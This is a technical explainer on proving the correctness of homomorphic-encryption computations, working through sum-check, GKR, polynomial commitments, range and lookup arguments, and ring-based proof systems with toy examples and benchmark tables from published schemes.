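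2. The client now has to check that W(9) = 31 fits the weights and inputs. The weights lie on the line U(A) = 3 + 2A and the inputs on V(A) = 2 + 2A. On any line, the value at 9 is −8 times the value at 0 plus 9 times the value at 1. So W(9) should equal −8·U(0)V(0) + 9·U(1)V(1), which is the sum of h(A) = (17A − 8)·U(A)·V(A) over A = 0 and A = 1.
3. For this second sum-check, the server sends h(A) = 53 + 22A + 37A² + 68A³. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 31 modulo 101, picks the challenge 4, and gets h(4) = 35.
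4. The client computes U(4) = 11 and V(4) = 10 from the weights and inputs. Then 60 × 11 × 10 = 6,600, which is 35 modulo 101, and the client accepts.

Changing 20 to 21 turns the line into 6 + 15X, which agrees with 6 + 14X only at X = 0, so any other challenge exposes the change without the client looking at an individual product. If the client had instead checked one product at random, it would have missed a change to the other.

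In a large circuit, the polynomial for a layer has about log₂ S variables, where S is the number of gates. For arbitrary wiring, GKR uses the formula

W_i(z) = Σ add(z, b, c)·(W_(i+1)(b) + W_(i+1)(c)) + mult(z, b, c)·W_(i+1)(b)·W_(i+1)(c),

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer below. The polynomial add is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of b and c, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Each sum-check ends with claims about two values of the next layer. To merge them, the client draws a line through the two points, the server sends the layer's polynomial restricted to that line, and the client continues with one random point on it.

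The number of rounds grows with the circuit's depth times log S, and the server's extra work is roughly proportional to S. The client must also evaluate add and mult, which is quick when the circuit repeats a simple pattern. For irregular wiring, Cascudo and colleagues describe the regular parts with short formulas and store only the gates that exist, because a full table of all possible gates would be too big.

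The client doesn't have to stay online, because the server can compute each challenge as a hash of all the messages so far (the Fiat–Shamir transform) and send the whole proof at once. But a cheating server can then retry as often as it likes, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success. Researchers have also found attacks on this transform in some GKR-based systems. Cascudo, Costache and colleagues report in *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* that these attacks don't work against their version.

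### Fixing inputs that the client doesn't have

In the last step of the example, the client computed U(4) and V(4) itself, which it can do for its own ciphertexts but not for secret weights. The server also supplies many helper values, such as quotients and digits, which would take too long to send. If the server could choose these values after seeing the challenge, it could make a false claim pass.

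A polynomial commitment solves both problems. The server first sends a short digest that binds it to one polynomial. Later the client names a point, and the server returns the value there with a short proof. One family of commitments arranges the numbers in a matrix. In the example, the rows are (3, 2) and (5, 4), each with a weight and its input:

1. The server stretches each row (u, v) into the 101 values u + vj, for j from 0 to 100. It hashes every column of the stretched matrix and sends one hash that covers them all.
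2. The client asks for the values at the point 4. The server combines the rows with the weights −3 and 4, and returns −3·(3, 2) + 4·(5, 4) = (11, 10).
3. The client picks a random column, say j = 6, and the server reveals its entries, 15 and 29. The client checks them against the hash. It then compares −3 × 15 + 4 × 29 = 71 with 11 + 10 × 6 = 71.

If the server had answered (12, 9), its line 12 + 9j would match the true line 11 + 10j only at j = 1, so checking a random column would almost certainly catch the error. The client also needs to run a similar test, with random weights, to check that the stretched rows are close to lines.

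This is wasteful for four numbers, but a million numbers fit into a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and the client then handles one combined row and some columns. The Brakedown scheme works similarly but stretches the rows differently, and its checking time grows with the square root of the data's size. BaseFold, a newer scheme that Cascudo and colleagues adapt to rings, takes the server slightly longer but makes checking much faster on large data.

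### Simulating one modulus in another

To use these tools on ciphertexts, the server has to express its homomorphic operations as a circuit. Most proof systems do their arithmetic modulo one large prime, often 254 bits long. With the CKKS parameters from earlier, a ciphertext uses 28 primes of about 50 bits, and key switching adds six more. The proof has to simulate every reduction modulo one of these smaller primes.

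Suppose the proof system works modulo 101 and the server wants to prove that 5 × 6 = 2 modulo 7. It supplies a quotient 4 and a remainder 2, and the circuit checks that

5 × 6 = 7 × 4 + 2.

This equation alone doesn't prove that the remainder is correct. The server could claim the remainder 3 with the quotient 76, because 7 × 76 + 3 = 535, which is also 30 modulo 101. The server therefore also has to prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 6 and the quotient between 0 and 5. Then both sides stay below 101, so the equation holds for ordinary whole numbers.

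A range check proves that a number lies in a small interval. The simplest method splits the number into bits. The server supplies the bits, proves that each satisfies b·b = b, which in a field is true only of 0 and 1, and proves that the bits add up to the number with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. Many proof systems measure a computation in constraints, which are equations of the form A·B = C between weighted sums. A 50-bit range check takes about 50 constraints, and a reduction modulo a 50-bit prime takes about 100, compared with one for the multiplication itself.

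Viand and colleagues save some of this work by postponing reductions. A product of four 60-bit numbers has at most 240 bits, so it fits below a 254-bit prime, and the server can reduce once at the end. They calculate that this cuts the number of reductions by a factor of four. Splitting the 60-bit modulus into two 30-bit primes halves the work again.

A proof system that used the ciphertext's own prime would not need to simulate the ciphertext's modular arithmetic, but a ciphertext has many primes and drops one at every rescaling. The size requirements also conflict, because for a fixed N a larger modulus weakens the encryption, while proof systems built on elliptic curves need a large prime to be secure.

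### How large the circuit becomes

Most of the server's work consists of number-theoretic transforms, which are made of small steps called butterflies. A butterfly takes two numbers u and v and a known constant w, and computes u + wv and u − wv. For the polynomial 3 + 2X modulo 17, with w = 4, this gives 11 and 12, as in the earlier example. A transform for N = 65,536 has 16 rounds of 32,768 butterflies, or 524,288 in total.

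With 28 primes, six extra primes and five digits, a textbook implementation of one ciphertext multiplication needs about this many transforms:

| Step | Transforms |
| --- | --- |
| Convert d₂ back to coefficients | 28 |
| Convert the five digits to values modulo the other primes | 142 |
| Divide both halves by P | 68 |
| Rescale both halves | 56 |
| Total | 294 |

That makes about 154 million butterflies. Each contains one product that needs reducing, so at 100 constraints per reduction, one ciphertext multiplication takes about 15 billion constraints. This excludes the base conversions and the products with the evaluation key. Even if the eightfold saving of Viand and colleagues carried over fully, one multiplication would still take about 2 billion constraints.

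The proof can check each output of a transform directly instead of checking every butterfly. Each output is a weighted sum of 65,536 inputs with known weights, and the sum has at most 116 bits, so one reduction per output is enough. But 294 transforms have 19 million outputs, and their range checks need over 2 billion constraints. The server would also need a special protocol for the weighted sums, because writing out all their terms takes 4.3 billion entries per transform.

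Measurements on much smaller problems gave similar results. Viand and colleagues used Groth16, a SNARK with very short proofs, to prove a single tensor product without key switching, with N = 8,192 and a 137-bit modulus. The homomorphic computation took 2 milliseconds and the proof took 196 seconds, about 100,000 times as long. The client could check the proof in 2 milliseconds. A slightly larger computation, which included rescaling and noise to hide the server's data, took 634 seconds to prove.

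TFHE uses smaller rings, but its bootstrapping is a long computation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Efficient Public Verification* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Thibault and Walter in which proving one bootstrap took about 20 minutes. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowness to simulating polynomial operations with many operations modulo the proof system's 64-bit prime.

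### Rounding, digits and noise

Ciphertext additions and tensor products are polynomials in the coefficients, but rescaling and key switching are not, because they involve rounding and splitting numbers into digits. As with modular reductions, the server supplies the result, and the circuit checks an equation and a range.

For rescaling, take the coefficient −221,312 from the toy tensor product. Dividing by 100 gives −2,213 with remainder −12, and the circuit checks that

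−221,312 = 100 × (−2,213) − 12.

The server also has to prove that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Otherwise a quotient of 0 with a remainder of −221,312 would also pass.

In key switching, the toy coefficient 98,725 becomes the digits 5, 2, 7, 8 and 9. A server could claim that the first "digit" is 98,725 and the other four are 0. Weighted by powers of ten, these also add up to 98,725, but they bring back the large error that splitting into digits is meant to prevent.

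The server's secret weights, and any noise it adds to hide its network, also need range checks to show that they are small. A polynomial is considered small if its largest coefficient is small, and no short formula using only additions and multiplications finds the largest of 65,536 coefficients.

A polynomial equation can express a range, but only at a high degree. The equation t(t − 1)(t − 2)…(t − 9) = 0 holds exactly for the digits 0 to 9 and has degree 10. The same kind of equation for all 50-bit numbers would have degree 2^50.

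Rounding is easier in some other number systems. Modulo 16, t⁴ is 1 for every odd t and 0 for every even t, so the degree-4 polynomial t⁴ equals the last binary digit of t. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* similarly runs GKR over a ring in which rounding is a low-degree polynomial. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) extends sum-check itself to approximate arithmetic. The t⁴ trick, however, needs a modulus that is a power of a small prime, and CKKS normally uses products of large primes.

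### Lookup arguments

Range checks are so common that proof systems have a faster method for them, called a lookup argument. The server commits to all the numbers it needs to check and proves in one go that each appears in a public table of allowed values. Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues survey the main techniques, including LogUp, in *SoK*.

Suppose the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the server's numbers are 2, 0, 2, 3. The server counts how often it uses each entry, which gives 1, 0, 2 and 1, and commits to these counts. LogUp then compares two sums of fractions at a random point x:

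1/(x+2) + 1/(x+0) + 1/(x+2) + 1/(x+3) = 1/(x+0) + 0/(x+1) + 2/(x+2) + 1/(x+3).

If every number is in the table and the counts are right, the two sides are the same function. At x = 5, both give 76 modulo 101. If the server replaces the 3 with a 7, the left side contains 1/(x+7), and no choice of counts produces that fraction on the right. The two sides then agree at only a few values of x, and the client picks x after the server has committed to the counts. The client can check the two sums with sum-check. (The field has to be large enough that the counts can't wrap around.)

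A table of all 50-bit numbers would have 2^50 entries, which is far too many, so the server cuts each number into five 10-bit pieces and looks up each piece in a table with 1,024 entries. A reduction then takes about ten lookups and a few constraints, instead of roughly 100 constraints. For limits that aren't powers of two, the server makes two checks. For example, r lies between 0 and 6 if both r and r + 1 lie between 0 and 7.

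Some lookup methods prepare a large table in advance, so that the server's later work barely depends on the table's size. Hafezi and colleagues estimate that preparing a table of 2^32 entries takes days on a high-performance server. For tables with a regular structure, including range tables, they recommend splitting the table into pieces. They warn that a lookup argument may not be worthwhile for a single range check, but a server that proves FHE operations has millions to do at once.

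### Rotations

A rotation replaces X with a power such as X⁵, which only reorders the coefficients and changes some signs. In a circuit where every coefficient is a separate number, the server only has to connect the wires differently, but the client has to account for the new wiring in the polynomials add and mult.

Treating a whole polynomial as one object in the proof system would avoid most of the 15 billion constraints, but the substitution then becomes a problem. Ring additions and multiplications act separately on each of the N values that the number-theoretic transform gives, so no combination of them can move values to other places in the list, as replacing X with X⁵ does.

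*Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) adds a special check for such substitutions to a proof system that works over rings. Huang and colleagues point to two similar steps in TFHE-style bootstrapping, where the server has to turn a number α into the polynomial X^α and extract single coefficients from a polynomial.

### Random checks in a ring

A proof system that works directly in R_q doesn't have to simulate the modulus or prove the transforms one by one. Viand and colleagues tested one such system, Rinocchio, on the tensor product that took Groth16 196 seconds, and Rinocchio took 0.32 seconds. However, it doesn't support rounding, and one run reaches only about 60 bits of soundness, so they ran it three times.

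The lower soundness comes from the structure of the ring. Take N = 2 and the prime 17, where X² = −1 has the solutions 4 and 13. Then

(X − 4)(X − 13) = X² − 17X + 52 = X² + 1 = 0,

although neither factor is 0. Mathematicians call such factors zero divisors, and they break the rule that different lines meet at most once. Consider the lines T and (X − 3)·T, where T stands for a challenge from the ring. Their difference is (X − 4)·T, which is 0 at T = 0, but also at T = X − 13 and at every other multiple of X − 13. The lines agree at 17 of the 289 elements of the ring. In a field with 289 elements, they would agree at one.

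X − 4 has the value 0 at 4 and 9 at 13. If a server cheats in only one of the two values, it is therefore checked only modulo 17, however many elements the ring has.

Sum-check still works in a ring if the client picks its challenges from a set in which the difference of any two distinct elements has an inverse. Huang and colleagues call this an exceptional set. Suppose two lines agree at two distinct elements e and e′ of the set, and let a be the difference of their slopes. Then a·(e − e′) = 0, and multiplying by the inverse of e − e′ gives a = 0, so the lines are the same. The usual bound then holds, with the size of the exceptional set in place of |F|.

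In the example, the numbers 0 to 16 form an exceptional set, and no larger one exists. Among any 18 elements, two must have the same value at X = 4, so their difference is 0 there and has no inverse. When the modulus is a product of several primes, the smallest one limits the size of the set. With 50-bit primes, the client can choose from about 2^50 challenges, and a sum-check with 30 variables and degree 3 has an error of up to 2^(−43). A server that computes its own challenges by hashing could keep trying until a false proof passes.

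The remedy is to choose primes for which the ring splits into fewer, larger pieces. With N = 4 and the prime 5,

X⁴ + 1 = (X² − 2)(X² + 2),

and neither factor splits further, because neither 2 nor 3 is a square modulo 5. The ring then consists of two fields with 25 elements each, instead of four with 5, and the client can have 25 challenges. For larger N, Cascudo and colleagues use 49-bit primes for which every piece has degree 4, so each is a field with about 2^196 elements. Such a prime leaves the remainder 1 when divided by N/2 but not when divided by N.

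The number-theoretic transform then has to stop two rounds early, and the server multiplies the remaining four-coefficient pieces by the schoolbook method. For N = 16,384 and six primes, Cascudo and colleagues measured 8.46 milliseconds for a CKKS multiplication this way, 7.39 with two-coefficient pieces, and 7.20 with an ordinary implementation. The client's packing doesn't change, because CKKS slots don't depend on how the ring splits modulo a prime.

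Zero divisors can also give the equation b·b = b solutions other than 0 and 1, so satisfying it doesn't always prove that b is a bit. In the ring with N = 2 and the prime 17, for example, 9 − 2X satisfies the equation because its values at 4 and 13 are 1 and 0. Huang and colleagues use the equation to check digits and state that only 0 and 1 satisfy it in their ring, but this isn't true of every ring used in FHE.

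Range checks remain awkward even with a good set of challenges, because they concern single coefficients while the proof system handles whole polynomials. With 300 bits per coefficient and N = 32,768, a table of every allowed polynomial would need 2^(300 × 32,768) entries. Cascudo and colleagues instead cut the coefficients into small pieces and looked those up, as one would for ordinary numbers. But their commitment accepted only ring elements, so each piece took up an entire polynomial with N coefficients, and the work of checking one polynomial grew with N². The range checks for a single ciphertext multiplication took 25 seconds on 48 processor threads. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, the same group packs many small pieces into each ring element. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, a 2026 poster, instead uses ring switching, which connects field-based proofs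 to ring-based ciphertexts.

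## Proving the computation on ciphertexts

The most direct way to check the server is to have it prove that it carried out every homomorphic operation correctly. The statement it proves has the form "these operations, applied to these input ciphertexts and evaluation keys, give this output ciphertext", and doesn't include the secret key.

Suppose the server has to double the toy message. The ciphertext is b = −58 + 474X and a = 317 + 42X, and the server returns −116 + 948X and 634 + 84X. Anyone can check that both halves are twice the originals without knowing the message, 3 + 2X, or s = 1 − X. A proof extends this kind of check to computations with billions of operations, without the checker having to repeat them.

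### Who can check the proof, and what it reveals

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (Fiore, 2024) describes a general scheme in which checking needs only public keys, and only the later decryption needs the secret key. The hospital could therefore leave the checking to an outside auditor who isn't allowed to see patient data.

The auditor learns nothing about the patient from the proof that the ciphertexts don't already reveal. If the network is public, anyone with the ciphertexts and evaluation keys can run the same operations and produce their own proof. An eavesdropper who could learn something from the proof could therefore learn it from the ciphertexts alone, and the encryption would already be broken. Huang and colleagues assume a public circuit, so they don't need a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the prover's secret inputs. A company that wants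 to keep its weights secret from the hospital does need one.

Some proofs are designated-verifier, meaning that checking them requires a secret, which the client creates during setup. This secret is separate from the decryption key. Viand and colleagues consider this arrangement natural for FHE, because only the holder of the decryption key can read the result and benefit from checking it.

### General proof systems on three small circuits

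Viand and colleagues tested four proof systems on BGV ciphertexts, using a rented machine with 16 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. They proved three computations:

1. The tensor product of two encrypted inputs.
2. x·v + w, where x is encrypted and v and w are the server's secret numbers.
3. (x − w)², followed by modulus switching, which is BGV's counterpart to rescaling.

In the second and third, the server also has to prove that its secret numbers are valid and that it added enough noise to hide them. The table gives the time to produce each proof, and the time to check the third one.

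| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | Checking 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulletproofs | 7,570 s | 3,957 s | 8,698 s | 576 s |
| Aurora | 1,555 s | 3,750 s | 5,028 s | 106 s |
| Groth16 | 196 s | 473 s | 634 s | 0.002 s |
| Rinocchio | 0.32 s | 305 s | 443 s | 0.18 s |
| Homomorphic computation alone | 0.002 s | 0.011 s | 0.014 s | – |

Bulletproofs and Aurora need no trusted setup, but they are impractical here because the client would spend minutes checking a computation that took the server 14 milliseconds. Groth16 needs a trusted setup once per circuit, which took 642 seconds for the third circuit. Anyone who keeps the random numbers used in the setup can forge proofs, so Viand and colleagues suggest that the client and server run it jointly, so that neither knows those numbers.

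None of the three computations includes a key switch, so even the third is only part of an ordinary ciphertext multiplication.

### Rinocchio and its limits

Ganesh, Nitulescu and Soria-Vazquez designed Rinocchio to work directly with ring elements. A tensor product consists of four ring products, and Rinocchio needs little more than one equation for each. Groth16 has to break them up into ordinary numbers. With N = 8,192 and three primes of about 45 bits, that is 98,304 multiplications, and at roughly 90 constraints per reduction it comes to about 9 million constraints. (Viand and colleagues' circuits had between 4 and 17 million.)

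Rinocchio is about 600 times faster than Groth16 on the first computation but only 1.4 times faster on the third. The likely reason is the extra range checks on the server's numbers and noise, where a proof system for ring elements has no advantage.

Key switching and rescaling have the same problem. If a server left them out, both the number of ciphertext parts and the size of the modulus would grow exponentially with depth, as Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues point out in *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs*. After five successive squarings, a ciphertext would have 33 parts instead of two, and a 40-bit scale would have grown to 1,280 bits.

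The server can also emulate the missing operations inside Rinocchio by splitting every coefficient into bits. Atapoor and colleagues estimate that this adds on the order of L·N·log Q constraints per key switch, where L is the number of primes and Q is the full modulus. For the parameters above, that is more than 3 million constraints, compared with four for the tensor product.

Adding machines shortens proving time but doesn't remove this overhead. *Dinocchio* (Sotiraki, Wang and Zhang, 2026) divides Rinocchio's work among many provers and combines their partial proofs. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the circuit has more than 4 billion constraints. In the paper's benchmarks, 128 provers finished the proof in 9.23 hours, about 108 times faster than Rinocchio, which would need about six weeks. The final proof is 11.4 megabytes, and the client checks it in under 16 seconds.

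### One proof for each prime

Most of the server's work is already ordinary arithmetic modulo one small prime at a time, so Atapoor and colleagues give each prime its own proof, using a lattice-based SNARK that works with small primes. This avoids both the large prime and the ring.

Key switching and modulus switching mix the primes, so a single proof per prime isn't enough. The server stops each proof where the primes mix and sends the client the intermediate ciphertexts. The client converts them from one prime to the others and uses the results as inputs to the next layer of proofs. These conversions are awkward to prove, but the client can easily compute them from the ciphertexts it has received.

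They tested this on a small network with up to 100 inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, with squaring as the activation. Each input was a separate BGV ciphertext with N = 4,096. With three primes and two layers, the server produced six proofs:

| | 5 inputs | 100 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setup, once | 1,821 s | 2,431 s |
| Proving | 116 s | 167 s |
| Checking | 0.60 s | 0.93 s |

The six proofs total 187 kilobytes, but the server needs 11.6 gigabytes of setup data to make them, partly because the primes are small. For a circuit with a million gates and a 30-bit prime, a cheating server has a probability of about 2^(−9) of passing one test, so the proof needs 15 tests. With 60-bit primes, four would be enough.

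Unlike the three computations of Viand and colleagues, this one includes key switching. But a client that knows the weights saves no time by using the proof. Even with 4,096 patients in the slots, running the network in the clear takes only about 1.3 million multiplications, which is milliseconds of work. Atapoor and colleagues calculate that the client saves work only if the network's width grows at least as fast as the square of its depth. The company could offer the proof to clients who don't have the weights, but it would have to restore the zero-knowledge part of the SNARK, which the implementation leaves out.

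### Key switching in the CRYPTO 2025 scheme

Cascudo and colleagues' proof for CKKS, presented at CRYPTO 2025, works in R_q and covers a complete ciphertext multiplication. Anyone can check it. The verifier checks the tensor product directly with GKR. For the key switch, the server supplies the digits of d₂ as extra inputs and proves that they are correct.

In CKKS, the digits usually come from the remainders that the server already stores. With the primes 13 and 17, the coefficient 180 has the remainders 11 and 10. The proof checks two things:

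1. The digits recombine to the coefficient. The number 170 leaves remainder 1 modulo 13 and 0 modulo 17, and 52 does the reverse. So 11 × 170 + 10 × 52 = 2,390, which is 180 modulo 221.
2. The digits are small. The first must lie between 0 and 12 and the second between 0 and 16.

A server could also supply 180 and 180. This pair passes the first check, because 170 + 52 = 222, which is 1 modulo 221. It fails the second check, and only one pair passes both.

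The first check is a weighted sum, so GKR can handle it. GKR can also handle the products of the digits with the evaluation keys. The second check and the remainder in rescaling both need range proofs.

Rescaling also moves an ordinary CKKS ciphertext to a smaller ring, because the server drops a prime. Cascudo and colleagues keep the prime and set its remainder to zero. In the example, if ordinary rescaling would drop 13, a result with remainder 10 modulo 17 becomes (0, 10), which is still in the original ring. The whole proof can therefore use one ring.

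The supplied values also make the circuit shallow. Normally, the second multiplication needs the result of the first. Once the server has committed to all the intermediate results, the proof can use them to check every multiplication in parallel. The circuit then has a depth of 4 regardless of the network's depth, which keeps the number of GKR rounds small.

In exchange, the server has to commit to far more data, which it does with a version of Brakedown. The fields Cascudo and colleagues use support a fast transform on short rows but not on long ones, so they cut each row into pieces and encode the pieces separately. This made the commitment ten times faster than the general version.

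The range proofs take most of the proving time. They take 25 seconds per multiplication on 48 threads, which is about 3,000 times as long as the CKKS multiplication itself if the parameters are comparable.

### Packing, folding and sparse wiring

The same group's follow-up of 2026, *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, replaces three parts of the scheme.

The first is the commitment to small numbers. A polynomial with 16,384 coefficients of 49 bits breaks into 81,920 pieces of 10 bits, and the 2025 scheme stored each piece in its own ring element. Storing each piece in a single coefficient instead takes only five ring elements. The range proof still runs as if the server had committed to each piece separately, and an extra layer converts queries about the pieces into queries about the packed elements. Cascudo and colleagues call this oracle packing. It speeds up the commitments for range proofs by a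 factor proportional to N. It also helps wherever FHE treats coefficients as separate numbers, as in rotations.

The second is the commitment scheme. The new one, BatchFold, builds on BaseFold, in which the server halves the length of a committed list in every round. For example, if the list is 3, 2, 5, 4 and the challenge is 4, the server combines neighbours to get 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 and 5 + 4 × 4 = 21. If the next challenge is 7, it gets 11 + 7 × 21 = 158, which is 57 modulo 101. A list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds, and the client checks a few random places in each round.

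A server with many lists can add them up with random weights and fold only the total. BatchFold also does this inside the ring. Modulo each prime, its ring splits into N/4 fields, which are all copies of one field. The earlier ring with N = 4 and the prime 5 shows how two fields can be copies of each other. In one of its two fields X² = 2, and in the other X² = 3. In the second field (2X)² = 12 = 2, so 2X behaves there exactly as X does in the first. The server can translate all the copies into one field and fold them together. This works only within each prime, because different primes give different fields.

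The third part is the commitment to the circuit's wiring, which the server stores as a list of the gates that exist. Earlier methods for committing to such lists were too slow over R_q. The new method, SparsePack, combines oracle packing with BatchFold.

Cascudo and colleagues tested the system on three networks that sort records into two classes. Each has 30 inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers, with x² as the activation. Their software converts a network written in Keras, a common machine-learning library, into additions and multiplications, runs these under CKKS, and produces the GKR circuit used in the proof.

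| Hidden layers | Ciphertext multiplications | Circuit size | Dense circuit size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 and 64 | 192 | 2^37 | 2^15 |
| 64 and 16 | 80 | 2^33 | 2^13 |
| 32 and 16 | 28 | 2^30 | 2^12 |

The circuit size presumably counts all possible gates, while the dense size counts only those that exist. For the largest network, the circuit size is 137 billion and the dense size is about 33,000.

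The two larger networks have one multiplication for each hidden neuron, because the server squares each neuron's value once. By that rule the smallest should have 48 multiplications, so the 28 may be a misprint.

At 25 seconds per multiplication, the range proofs of the 2025 scheme would take 80 minutes for the largest network and 33 minutes for the middle one. Packing should eliminate most of that time, but the range proofs are only part of the proving work.

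The largest network has the same hidden layers as Kun's fraud detector, so these sizes are realistic for a small task. But two rounds of squaring need few levels, so the server never has to bootstrap. Cascudo and colleagues' own comparison of proof systems has a question mark next to efficient bootstrapping for the 2025 scheme. With Lattigo's settings, a CKKS bootstrap needs about 78 rotations, each with a key switch. At 25 seconds each, the range proofs would take more than half an hour, and longer in the large ring used for bootstrapping.

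### Proving a bootstrap

TFHE is an easier place to start because its ring is small and its bootstrap repeats one step for every bit of the key. *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs*, a post by the encryption company Zama, describes how Thibault and Walter used the proof system plonky2 to prove one bootstrap in 20 minutes.

They first tried to write the whole bootstrap as a single circuit. A rented machine with 128 gigabytes of memory ran out of space, even with toy parameters. The bootstrap is a loop of 600 to 700 similar steps, though, so they proved the steps one at a time. Each proof covers two things: the current step, and a check of the proof for the previous step. The last proof therefore covers the whole loop, and the server never has to hold more than one step in memory. A laptop has enough memory for this. (Cryptographers call the technique incrementally verifiable computation.)

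They also changed TFHE to suit the proof system. They replaced its usual modulus with plonky2's 64-bit prime, and rebuilt the key switch from the operation that the loop uses so that one small circuit could serve for every step. They still aimed for 128-bit security with the modified parameters.

The 20 minutes on what Zama calls a typical rented machine is nearly two seconds per step. Programs that can prove any computation without a special circuit were at least 100 times slower, so they would take more than a day. Zama concluded in its post that verifiable FHE was "on the verge of practicality", which seems optimistic for neural networks. With one bootstrap per ReLU, proving a network with 1,000 ReLUs would take about two weeks on the same machine.

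Huang and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch between the ring and the proof system's prime. They use FHEW, a close relative of TFHE that encrypts single bits, because its bootstrap stays almost entirely in one ring. They describe the bootstrap with constraints whose entries are ring elements, and check that each digit b is binary with the equation b·b = b. The bootstrap then needs roughly one constraint per ring operation.

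The time to check a proof grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, but the time to produce one grows with the square of that size. The wiring is again the cause, because the server commits to a full table of possible connections between gates, although most entries are zero. Huang and colleagues expect that a commitment for sparse tables would make proving time grow roughly linearly, and leave this as an open problem.

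In June 2026, Deo and Tremblay Thibault replaced the loop's repeated proof checks with folding, which merges two claims of the same kind into one. Suppose the server claims that 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15. With a random challenge of 7, these merge into 3 × (4 + 7 × 5) = 12 + 7 × 15, and both sides equal 117. If the second claim had been 3 × 5 = 16, the right side would be 124 and the merged claim would be false. The server folds each step into a running claim and has to prove only the final merged claim. Real steps also multiply unknown values together, so folding them takes extra terms.

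Their version is based on lattices and works with ring elements, so it fits TFHE's arithmetic. The proofs were smaller than the best earlier ones but took much longer to produce and check. Part of the difficulty is that every step also has to recompute the random challenge, which is a hash. They say that nobody yet has a good hash function that a proof system over rings can express efficiently.

### A matrix product that the client can check quickly

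A proof system for one operation can avoid most of these obstacles. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* covers only the product of a public matrix and an encrypted vector. The server never multiplies two ciphertexts, rotates a ciphertext or rescales one, so the proof does not have to cover key switching.

The method stores the vector in the coefficients of polynomials. Take N = 2, a row of weights (3, 5) and inputs (2, 4), whose weighted sum is 26. The client encrypts 2 + 4X and the server encodes the row as 3 − 5X. Then

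(3 − 5X)(2 + 4X) = 6 + 2X − 20X² = 26 + 2X,

because X² = −1. The constant term is the weighted sum. In general, the server multiplies each ciphertext by a small known polynomial and adds up the results, and the client decrypts only the constant term for each row.

The proof then has to show that the server did these ring products correctly. Checking them at a random ring element would run into zero divisors, so the server first undoes the rule X² = −1. It supplies the multiple of X² + 1 that the rule removed, which is −20 here:

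(3 − 5X)(2 + 4X) = 26 + 2X − 20(X² + 1).

This is an equation between ordinary polynomials, and the client can test it at a random number. At X = 7, for example, both sides are −960. The test leaves a matrix-vector product in a field, which sum-check handles well. The designers call this step ring switching, and the real proof applies it to the ciphertext halves.

The designers' poster uses N = 1,024 and a single 64-bit prime, at about 100-bit security. Proving took between 0.57 and 101.55 seconds, depending on matrix size, and the proofs were 183 to 250 kilobytes. The commitment accounts for over half of the proving time and nearly all of the proof's size, so a better commitment scheme would reduce both.

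They set the strict requirement that encrypting, checking and decrypting together take the client less time than multiplying the unencrypted matrix and vector. Their scheme meets it from t = 2^7 and n = 2^8 upwards, where t and n describe the size of the matrix, and there the server needs only seconds to make the proof. They say it is the first such scheme to meet the requirement at scale.

The ciphertext sizes suggest that t counts ciphertexts of 1,024 numbers each, while n counts rows. The threshold would then be a matrix with 131,072 columns and 256 rows, or about 34 million weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has half as many weights but 16 times as many rows. Each row produces an output ciphertext of about 16 kilobytes, so the server would send back about 67 megabytes for that layer.

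The test also leaves out the time to send data. At the threshold, the client would send about 1 megabyte and receive about 4. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, that takes roughly 0.4 seconds, longer than an ordinary processor takes to do 34 million multiplications.

There are further conditions:

- The company has to publish the matrix, which rules out secret weights.
- The numbers have four bits, and the result is exact only modulo 16. A layer of a real network needs more bits than that.
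- The proof covers one matrix product and no activation function. To run a whole network this way, the client would have to decrypt after every layer, apply the activation itself and encrypt again.

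## Computing the proof under encryption

Most of a proof about ciphertexts covers key switching, rounding and range checks, which come from the encryption rather than the network. The server can leave these out by proving instead that the agreed network, run on the client's unencrypted record, gives the number inside the returned ciphertext. Because the server can't see the record, it runs the prover's program homomorphically, as it ran the network, and gets an encrypted proof. The client decrypts the proof and checks it.

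A statement about the plaintexts is far smaller than one about the ciphertexts. At N = 65,536, a textbook description of one ciphertext multiplication took about 15 billion constraints. In BFV, that operation multiplies at most 65,536 pairs of plaintext numbers, so the statement about the plaintexts needs at most 65,536 constraints.

The server can also switch keys, rescale and bootstrap however it likes, because the proof doesn't cover these steps. If noise corrupts a value, the claim about the plaintexts becomes false and the client rejects it. A proof about the ciphertexts would still pass, since the server carried out the agreed operations.

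### One proof, message by message

This example uses the same weighted sum as the GKR example, with weights 3 and 5, inputs 2 and 4, and arithmetic modulo 101. The client has encrypted the inputs with an exact scheme. The server has computed Enc(6) and Enc(20), added them, and claims that the sum is correct.

1. The server sends Enc(26). It also subtracts Enc(6) from Enc(20) and sends Enc(6) and Enc(14), the encrypted coefficients of the line 6 + 14X.
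2. The client decrypts all three and checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 26. It picks the challenge 9, computes 6 + 14 × 9 = 132, or 31 modulo 101, and sends the 9 unencrypted.
3. The server now needs the polynomial (17A − 8)(3 + 2A)(v₀ + v₁A), where v₀ and v₁ describe the inputs. It has them only as ciphertexts, but it knows the rest, which multiplies out to −24 + 35A + 34A². The four coefficients are therefore −24v₀, 35v₀ − 24v₁, 34v₀ + 35v₁ and 34v₁. The server computes them from Enc(v₀) and Enc(v₁) and sends four ciphertexts.
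4. The client decrypts them and gets 53, 22, 37 and 68. It checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 31, picks the challenge 4, and gets 35.
5. The client evaluates the weights and its own inputs at 4, which gives 11 and 10. Since 60 × 11 × 10 is 35 modulo 101, it accepts.

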